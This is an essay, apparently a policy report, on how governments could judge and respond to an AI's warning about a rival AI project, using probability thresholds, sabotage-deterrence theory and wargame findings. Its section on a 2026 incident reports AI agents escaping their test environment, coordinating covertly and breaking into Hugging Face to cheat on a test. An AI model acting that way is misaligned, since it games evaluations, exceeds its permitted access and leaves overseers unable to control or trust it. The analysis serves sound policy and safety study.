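The success of the Ukraine campaign tempted officials to release less certain intelligence. Gustafson and colleagues report that officials later released claims in which they had only medium or low confidence, to get ahead of Putin. One official said that the intelligence did not have to be solid. If a few of these claims proved false, officials could lose the trust that their correct warning had won back.

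### What an AI's 70 per cent rests on

Suppose the AI in the opening case puts the chance that the foreign project will cause a catastrophe at 70 per cent. Leaders need to know what probability it started from. Its evidence must be 2.3 times as likely if the project is dangerous as if it is safe to raise the estimate from 50 per cent to 70, and about 114 times as likely to raise it from 2 per cent. A leader who thinks 2 per cent is the right starting point, and learns that the AI started from 50, should put the chance at only about 4.5 per cent on the same evidence.

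They should also ask how much the estimate depends on any one source. Suppose the AI started from 10 per cent and has two independent pieces of evidence. A defector's account is seven times as likely if the project is dangerous, and the project's published papers are three times as likely. Together they raise the probability to 70 per cent, but without the defector's account it would be 25 per cent. The leader's staff can test the AI's answer by removing the defector's report from the file and asking a fresh copy of the AI for its estimate. If the fresh copy still gives 65 per cent, the AI's account of what its estimate depends on was wrong.

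The AI needs to state the value of waiting separately from its confidence. It might expect an inspection to move its estimate from the present 70 per cent to either 95 or 20. For these figures to be consistent, it must think 95 is twice as likely as 20. That inspection would be worth several weeks' delay, if there is time. If the AI instead expects its estimate to stay between 65 and 75 per cent whatever anybody finds, leaders gain little by waiting.

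Some experts prefer vague words because they fear that precise numbers will bias decision-makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, note that researchers have rarely tested this claim. A bare "70 per cent" could well make the AI's estimate sound more scientific than it is. But "70 per cent, low confidence" might be worse, since a busy minister could take it to mean "probably not". It would be clearer to write that the AI puts the chance of a catastrophe at 70 per cent, that this estimate depends mostly on one defector, that other systems' estimates range from 20 to 80 per cent, and that an inspection could change the AI's estimate.

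### Right about the threat, wrong about what followed

In both cases, American analysts understood what the adversary was doing but misjudged what would happen next. They expected Assad to go to war if anyone bombed his reactor, but he did nothing, as Dagan had predicted. They also expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two, and The Intercept (2022) reports that the Biden administration secretly withdrew some of its intelligence personnel from Ukraine as a result. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that analysts were overcompensating for their mistake in Afghanistan months earlier, when they expected the government to hold out and it collapsed. An AI could likewise describe a rival's project accurately but misjudge how the rival's government would respond to an attack.

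The two cases also show that a true warning may not lead to the action that the people giving it want, whether or not leaders believe it. Bush's advisers mostly agreed about the reactor but argued about what to do, while the European allies could see the Russian troops and argued about what Putin intended. Clearer wording might have helped with the argument over Putin's intentions, but it probably would not have settled the one over how to respond to the reactor.

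Two cases cannot show how much the wording mattered, because nobody knows what Bush would have done if Hayden had said "95 per cent" and left out the label. Nor can they show that leaders should be quicker to act on warnings, since both of these warnings were correct. A leader who acted quickly on the 2002 warnings about Iraqi weapons would have done badly, because those were wrong. Hayden was also fairly sure that Israel would destroy the reactor if the United States did not, so Bush took much less risk in declining to strike than a leader without such an ally would.

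## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

A head of government who receives the AI's warning has many options milder than bombing a data centre. Evidence far too weak to justify a strike may be enough to justify calling the rival's government. The table compares six responses, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | Cost if the warning is false | Can leaders undo it? | Does it yield new evidence? |
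|---|---|---|---|
| Share the evidence with the rival | Exposed sources, some embarrassment | No | Yes, from the rival's answer |
| Ask for outside evaluation | Staff time, some goodwill | Yes | Yes, more than any other response |
| Propose a joint pause | Lost progress on both sides | Mostly | Some, and it gives evaluators time |
| Cut off chips or services | Lost sales, retaliation | Partly | Little |
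| Sabotage the project | Damage, lost trust, retaliation | Seldom | Some, if the intruders also read its files |
| Strike it | Deaths, possibly war | No | Almost none |

Sharing the evidence is riskier than it looks, because it cannot be undone and the rival might use the evidence to identify an informant. Cutting off chips would do little within five months, because the rival probably already has the chips it needs for its next training run. Sabotaging the training of an AI that may be unsafe could make it more dangerous. A strike could destroy the records needed to check whether the warning was true.

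A pause needs to be joint because a project that stops alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. According to a summary by Fudan University, the company thought a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, and wanted laboratories in several countries to stop together, subject to verification. The leaders in the opening case would therefore have to offer to stop their own project too. That is a bigger sacrifice than sending evaluators, but it gives the rival a reason to agree.

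### A threshold for acting

A simple formula shows how strong the evidence has to be for each response. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is true, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, *C* the cost of acting and *r* the share of the harm that acting would avert. If leaders do nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. If they act, they pay *C* whether or not the warning is true, and the remaining expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Acting is better than doing nothing when

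*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose the catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm. This figure and the others below are invented. The variable *r* allows for the chance that the rival refuses or the measure fails.

| Response | *C* | *r* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the evidence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Ask for outside evaluation | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Propose a joint pause | 20 | 0.2 | 10% |
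| Cut off chips or services | 15 | 0.1 | 15% |
| Sabotage | 60 | 0.3 | 20% |
| Strike | 200 | 0.5 | 40% |

The AI's illustrative figures gave a 41 per cent chance that the project would cause a catastrophe within five months. The lower figure of 33 per cent also accounts for whether stopping the project would work, which *r* already includes. A strike only just meets the threshold at 41 per cent and falls short at 27 per cent, the figure for a single flag. The result also depends heavily on *r*. If the rival keeps copies of its AI elsewhere and a strike would avert only a fifth of the harm, the threshold rises to 100 per cent, so no evidence could be strong enough to justify a strike.

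Passing the threshold means only that a response is better than doing nothing. To choose among responses, leaders should compare their net benefits, *prL* − *C*. When *p* is 41 per cent, the net benefit is 5 units for a strike and 122 for a request for evaluation. With these figures, a strike would beat the request only if leaders were more than 99.5 per cent sure of the warning. If the rival has already refused evaluation, the request is no longer an option, but a strike would still be worse than sabotage unless *p* were above 70 per cent.

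Evaluation is also valuable because it can change *p* before leaders choose a harsher response. Suppose evaluators would find a serious fault 80 per cent of the time in a dangerous project and 10 per cent of the time in a safe one. Finding one would raise the chance of catastrophe from 41 to 85 per cent. Finding none would lower it to about 13 per cent, which is still high enough to justify a joint pause but too low to justify sabotage or a strike. Leaders can evaluate first only if there is time.

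### If the loss is extinction

Many people who worry about AI would object that 1,000 is much too small a number for the end of humanity. If *L* is a million and a strike still costs 200, the threshold falls to 0.04 per cent. If *L* is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify a strike. Hardly anyone could show that an advanced AI project has less than a 0.04 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the formula seems to imply that leaders should bomb nearly all such projects, including their own.

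US Vice-President Dick Cheney reasoned in much this way in November 2001, when officials were discussing Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

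Cheney was right that a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack deserves a serious response. But treating that chance as a certainty multiplies the expected benefit of acting by 100 without changing the harm that acting would cause. With the figures above, a strike when the chance is 1 per cent would avert an expected 5 units of harm and cause 200, but someone following the doctrine would count 500 units averted. The doctrine also removes most of the reason to check a warning, because a check that lowered the estimated chance from 60 per cent to 2 per cent would not change the response.

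The United States responded to the scientists much more mildly than the doctrine implies. Pakistan detained and questioned them, the CIA's director flew to Islamabad to press for more, and Washington froze the assets of the charity they had founded. These were modest steps that produced information, and a 1 per cent chance easily justified them. Suskind argues that the same thinking helped lead to the invasion of Iraq, where the losses were enormous.

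### A strike can cause a catastrophe too

The mistake in the extinction argument is to hold *C* fixed while *L* grows without limit. A strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe in the warning, *C* for a strike rises by 0.1 × *L*. The threshold for a strike is then 60 per cent when *L* is 1,000, and it never falls below 20 per cent, however large *L* becomes. If the war would be only half as bad as the catastrophe, perhaps because many people would survive it, the lower limit is 10 per cent. An evaluation has no comparable risk, so very large stakes strengthen the case for it much more than the case for a strike.

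Better AI probably wouldn't make such an attack safe. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even AGI is unlikely to give a state high confidence that it could disarm a country with well-protected nuclear forces. The attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, and could never fully rehearse the operation. Katzke and Futerman (*The Manhattan Trap*, 2024) point out that a government might still gamble on a limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons, believing it could contain the war. They were describing an attack on an American superintelligence project, but leaders in Washington could make the same bet.

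A strike may also make the original danger worse. If the rival rebuilt in secret and dropped its safety work to catch up, *r* would be below zero and no probability would justify the strike.

The rival's AI may also be warning its leaders that this side's project is dangerous. If each government's AI has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one government receives a false alarm is almost 10 per cent with two governments and 23 per cent with five. A rule that lets a government strike on its AI's warning alone is therefore much more dangerous when every government follows it. If both sides have received such warnings, they could share them with each other, and each would have a reason to accept a joint pause.

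### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect governments to attack threatening AI projects whatever a formula recommends. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a rival racing towards superintelligence threatens other states because it may lose control of its AI, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They argue that threatened states will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that a government that expects sabotage will not join the race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because the victim could destroy them in return.

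Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of escalation starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers degrade a training run. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think strikes are probably unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

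Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities. They also think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. If so, a request for evaluation would be more likely to succeed. Leaders might need that leverage because the rival may already know about the danger and accept it. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control.

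Under their theory, false alarms are very dangerous. They write that a government can expect sabotage of its AI project if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and an AI's mistaken warning could create that belief as easily as a correct one.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to start one. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. The date named by the AI in the opening case would not solve this problem, because the AI would be forecasting it from the same uncertain intelligence.

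He also thinks the threat lacks credibility, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, a situation he and two colleagues had earlier called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He points out that the nuclear stand-off rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to attack first. He proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI development and make their own societies more resilient.

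The objection about hundreds of targets is less convincing against covert sabotage, since a few insiders might be enough to spoil one training run. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker who expects to remain hidden. He adds that small wars can turn into big ones, and warns against secret attacks by governments that are not ready to be exposed. Mazarr's own proposal is weaker when the danger is a loss of control, because a promise not to attack doesn't make the rival's AI safe, and resilience might not be enough if control is lost.

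Game theorists disagree about whether the two sides could escape this contest. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. The possibility of preventive strikes makes the contest less stable, but shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would too. If so, reliable verification might be enough to restrain both sides without threats. A warning that both governments believed could move them from the prisoner's dilemma towards the trust dilemma, but a warning that only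 one believed would probably do the opposite.

### Why a believed warning may bring no action

The formula leaves out the leader's career. Even a justified strike could bring blame, because nobody could prove that it had prevented anything, while few people would hear of a decision to wait that turned out well. A leader who counts the personal blame for a strike as another 100 units will want to be 60 per cent sure, instead of 40, that the warning is true before striking. This caution makes a strike on a false alarm less likely, but if the warning is true, it risks other people's lives to protect the leader's reputation.

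The law is another obstacle. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war, which a state starts because an enemy is about to attack, may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not. The rival in the opening case is not about to attack anyone. Its leaders may believe their AI is safe, and government lawyers would struggle to present an expected accident as an armed attack. Sabotage would also break the rival's laws, though a government can deny it more easily.

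Most of the harsher responses also need other countries' help. Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies are essential to making advanced chips, so Washington could not fully cut off a rival's supply by itself. A long-range strike may require foreign bases or permission to cross foreign airspace. Allies would want to see the evidence, and Washington might withhold some of it, as it did before Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

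Opposition at home can stop a leader who has already decided to act. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, British intelligence judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. Prime Minister David Cameron wanted to join American strikes, but the House of Commons voted against him by 285 to 272, partly because members remembered Iraq. Cameron accepted the result. President Obama then asked Congress for approval and never ordered the strikes. An AI system's forecast would be harder to defend in such a debate than a response to an attack that had already killed hundreds of people. Leaders may also hold back without a vote against them, as President Bush did in 2007 when he declined to strike Syria's reactor even though he believed the evidence about it.

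### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, governments had a chance to respond to an AI danger without having to take anyone's word for it. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the AI agents escaped from their test environment, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

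The responses came from several directions:

- **16–21 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It took the main research model out of use and began an investigation with outside advisers.
- **23 July.** The president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of Congress proposed independent security audits and an AI Kill Switch Act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said the act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down.
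- **28 July.** More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
- **Early August.** Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).
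- **18 August.** OpenAI said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the company's first such pause over safety, and that its largest planned training runs of one type remained on hold.
- **26 August.** OpenAI published its technical report. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own on the same day.
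- **16 November.** California sued OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state wants a court order against the company's practices, repayment of losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

Congress moved much more slowly than its members' announcements suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that in mid-September the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) noted that there was still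 no federal law on how companies should report such incidents or who should investigate them. The European Union does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Nothing on the public record suggests that any government ordered OpenAI to stop training or restricted its supply of chips, and the pause was not joint.

A mild response may have been about right for the damage, since the agents obtained limited private data and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. So the incident doesn't show that governments would do as little about a danger to millions of lives. It also shows how long even the milder steps take when the evidence is good. The independent report appeared 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and California sued after 118 days, which is about four of the five months available in the opening case.

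The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI asked for an analysis only of events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although one of its own teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but provided little more than public information in response to subpoenas. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that every major AI company faces the same problem. If a state government struggles to get records from a company in its own territory, a foreign government can expect to get much less from a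 rival.

The pause is the most encouraging part of the response, but the break-in was only one of its causes. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also rated an unreleased model called Astra a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required it to pause development at that level. Having set the threshold beforehand probably made it easier to stop. Governments could agree now on what evidence would trigger an inspection or a joint pause, before any of them knows whose project will be under suspicion.

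OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its own training. When automated monitors raise one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue makes sense because a needless pause loses the company some time and money, and staff can restart the run the next day. Anyone proposing to bomb another country's data centre should carry the burden of proof themselves.

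## What officials have done in simulated AI crises

Officials have had much more practice with simulated AI crises than with real ones. RAND runs a series of games where players advise an imaginary American president during an AI emergency. RAND's Rich Girven wrote in autumn 2025 that his team had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

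In a typical session, 10 to 16 people act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. The game has two rounds and lasts two hours, and players do not have to prepare.

### A Chinese race to AGI

The scenario closest to the opening case comes from *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which describes six sessions. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company said that its own AI had crossed a threshold it considered to be AGI, and asked the government for support.

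Players found that their advice depended on whether these technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to judge such claims quickly. They also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

All the players had received the same reports. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. In the opening case, one minister might likewise see the warning as a reason to call the rival's capital, and another as a reason to sabotage the project.

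The intelligence in the game covered only what China was trying to build and how soon. Players had to judge the danger themselves, which may be why their views of it mattered so much. Ministers in the opening case would get an explicit warning from an AI that the rival's AI is unsafe, which might narrow their disagreement if they believed it. It is also unclear whether players' views of the danger shaped their policy preferences or the reverse. RAND's analysts rely on notes of the discussions, and a player who already wanted to compete with China could have played down the safety risks to support that position. Asking all the players about the danger before the game would have helped show which came first.

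In March 2026, RAND published a report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise, in which players reportedly favoured aggressive action against a Chinese system. This suggests that such groups would consider harsh measures against a rival's AI, but not that they would take them based only on an AI's warning.

### An attack with no known culprit

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions that began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In the scenario, the attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

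Players considered three main suspects for the attack. If China was responsible, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped human control, they thought the United States would have to work with China at once to lock down networks. A wrong guess would have been very damaging, because the government could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for its help against a rogue AI. Players were more inclined to act aggressively because they didn't know whether further attacks would follow.

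In the second round, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. In all four sessions they wanted to strike back at the AI, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also agreed in every session that they needed international cooperation, including with China, and said a back channel to Beijing set up beforehand would have helped.

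The warning in the opening case doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because it concerns a foreign project but the predicted danger is an accident. A leader who sees it as a foreign threat may choose the response meant for a hostile attack, even though the players wanted the rival's help against a rogue AI. A strike might leave some copies of the AI intact after bombing the country best placed to contain them.

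Players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications. The head of government could start on these straight away, without accusing anyone or deciding whether to believe the AI.

Only 17 of the 50 players in these sessions were current or former American officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. One session included only officials, while another had just one official. Smith and colleagues do not compare what the officials and the analysts recommended, so the results should not be treated as the views of officials alone.

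*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later RAND scenario with more players. In ten exercises, 119 people responded to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Their recommendations again depended on judgements, such as whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning.

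### When the government has backed the developer

The players in European exercises were more senior on the whole. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly funded and supported the model's developer.

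The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They also had no agreed definition of a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. To act against the developer, the government would have had to admit a mistake and turn on a company it considered strategically important.

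In the second round, a competitor let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards. The government's influence over the first developer was then of little use. The officials wanted help from other countries, but international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

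These exercises were about criminals misusing a model at home, so they are not direct evidence of whether leaders would attack a foreign project. But they suggest how the rival's leaders might react to an accusation. If those leaders had paid for the project and praised it in public, stopping it would embarrass them, and they might rely mainly on the people who built it for technical advice. They would have a better chance to back down if they were approached privately than if they were accused in public.

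Leaders who receive the warning could have a similar conflict of interest. A government that has invested heavily in the company whose AI gave the warning may not want to hear that the AI is unreliable.

### Players who are losing a race

In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by AI researchers, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

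Teams usually formed blocs along national lines. The bloc losing the race often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Hackers frequently stole AI models or the secrets behind them. Cutting off chip supplies slowed progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable. Even when teams agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common.

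The attacks are the closest parallel in these games to the strike in the opening case, but the motive seems to have been different. The losing teams attacked to avoid defeat, and they might have done so even if they had been certain the winner's AI was safe. If real leaders behave the same way, they could use a safety warning to justify an attack they already wanted to make, as in Iraq.

The facilitators became more worried that fear about AI could lead to direct military conflict. They also became more willing to accept that China might win the race, particularly if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. Such a guarantee could remove one reason to attack a rival, but it would not make the rival's AI safer.

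These findings are recollections that use "often" instead of a count. People remember a game that ended in war better than one that ended peacefully. The designers also built the game around a race and intended it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the results cannot be used to estimate how likely a race or a war is.

### Asking people directly about a strike

One small survey tested a decision closer to the one leaders would face. A researcher recruited 42 people from an online forum community and asked about half of them to imagine being the American president. In the scenario, a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and China intended to give it control of its systems, including military ones, within days or weeks. China appeared to be hiding its actions, and no more reliable intelligence would arrive in time. The president's national security team called this a plausible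 existential threat and unanimously recommended an immediate strike with all available capabilities. Of those who read this, 38 per cent authorised the strike.

That is about eight people out of 21. With so few answers, the true figure for similar people could be roughly 20 to 60 per cent. They were volunteers from a community with an unusual interest in AI, and none of them would have had to live with the consequences. The scenario also left out most of the reasons to hesitate. No adviser dissented, nobody offered a milder option, and there was no time for an inspection. Readers weren't told that China has nuclear weapons or how many people the strike might kill. Even so, most of them refused, which is perhaps the more surprising result.

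In the scenario, human advisers raised the alarm. No respondent read a version in which an AI raised it or in which the advisers disagreed, so the survey cannot show what persuaded the people who said yes.

The researcher mainly wanted to know whether reading about a crisis changes people's expectations of cooperation. Those who read the scenario put the chance of the United States and China allowing mutual inspections of their AI laboratories in the next 100 years at 28 per cent, compared with 23 per cent among those who hadn't. For a robust joint pause in AI development, the figures were 19 and 13 per cent. The differences are small and the sample is tiny, but there is no sign that reading about a war made people think agreements were less likely.

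### What a game can show

Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems whose important factors are not yet known. Players can discover that the government lacks something it would need. In all four Robot Insurgency sessions, players wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the United States could do it. The players were not a random sample, but their doubt still deserves attention because officials can investigate whether it is justified.

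Games are much worse at showing how often leaders would choose a particular response. If only half of all possible groups would cooperate with China against a rogue AI, four groups in a row would still do so about 6 per cent of the time. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested responses between sessions. And the players in each session heard one another's arguments, so their opinions were not independent, and a persuasive speech by a former deputy secretary could have swayed a dozen people.

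The organisers also decide what is true in the scenario and can tell the players. In Robot Insurgency, they told players in the second round that AI agents had carried out the attack, which ended the argument about the culprit. The head of government in the opening case may never get that confirmation. Players also know that nobody will die, so they may be bolder than real leaders.

### The missing experiment

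In the RAND scenarios described here, players learn of the danger from intelligence services, companies or the events themselves. They never have to decide whether to believe an AI system's warning that a rival project is dangerous.

Some other games have included an AI adviser. In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas asked people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities how best to use a new AI tool during a US-China crisis over Taiwan. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), human players repeatedly took the initiative against China and were sometimes aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive. That was a single game, played in December 2023 with AI that is now long out of date. Still, it suggests that an AI adviser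 could restrain leaders as well as alarm them.

Politicians and executives have also been rehearsing for other emergencies. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise with members of two House of Representatives committees, prompted by concern about American cyber defences. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that AI companies were planning for the "day after" a disaster, including a public revolt. The newest report in RAND's series, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption.

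In an experiment on the opening case, researchers would first ask officials how dangerous they think advanced AI is and how they see the rival state. Each official would then read the same warning, with the same evidence and probability, randomly attributed to an AI, to human analysts, or to both. Half of the officials in each group would also learn that an independent check had supported part of the warning, for example because outside researchers had repeated the rival's methods and found the predicted fault. The other half would learn that nobody had checked it, making six versions in total.

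Before talking to anyone, each official would write down how likely the catastrophe is and choose a response, from a phone call to a strike. The most useful comparisons would be these:

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| AI or analysts, neither checked | Officials weigh the same evidence differently depending on who presents it |
| Both or analysts alone, neither checked | An AI's agreement makes a human warning more persuasive |
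| AI with or without a check | A check can change how officials respond to an AI's warning |
| Effect of the check on the AI's warning or on the analysts' | Officials need outside confirmation more from one source than from the other |

A successful check is new evidence, so it should make officials more willing to act whatever the source of the warning. The last comparison is therefore the most informative about trust in AI. If officials' earlier views of the rival predicted their choices much better than any of the six versions did, improving the warning would probably change few decisions.

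Officials can be willing to act on a warning without judging it well, so the researchers should also give some of them a warning with a serious flaw in the evidence, such as a document with an impossible date like the one that exposed the Niger forgeries. They could then see whether people notice the flaw less often when an AI presents it. Officials who act on the sound warning and reject the flawed one are showing good judgement, but those who reject both may simply dislike AI.

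Finding enough officials would be the hardest part. The War College experiment on confidence levels had 223 national security professionals, and a sample that size would put about 37 in each of the six versions. At the usual standard of 80 per cent power, the researchers could then detect only a very large difference between two versions, such as 20 per cent of officials supporting a drastic measure in one and 50 per cent in the other. To detect a smaller difference, such as 30 per cent versus 45 per cent, they would need about 163 people per version, or nearly 1,000 in total.

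RAND's games show that samples of about this size are possible. According to Girven, the first 52 sessions took 1,400 player hours, or about 700 places in two-hour games. Split among six versions, that would be about 117 people each, enough to detect a difference between 30 and 48 per cent. But the players would have to record their answers privately before the discussion begins, because 52 sessions would provide fewer than nine group answers for each version.
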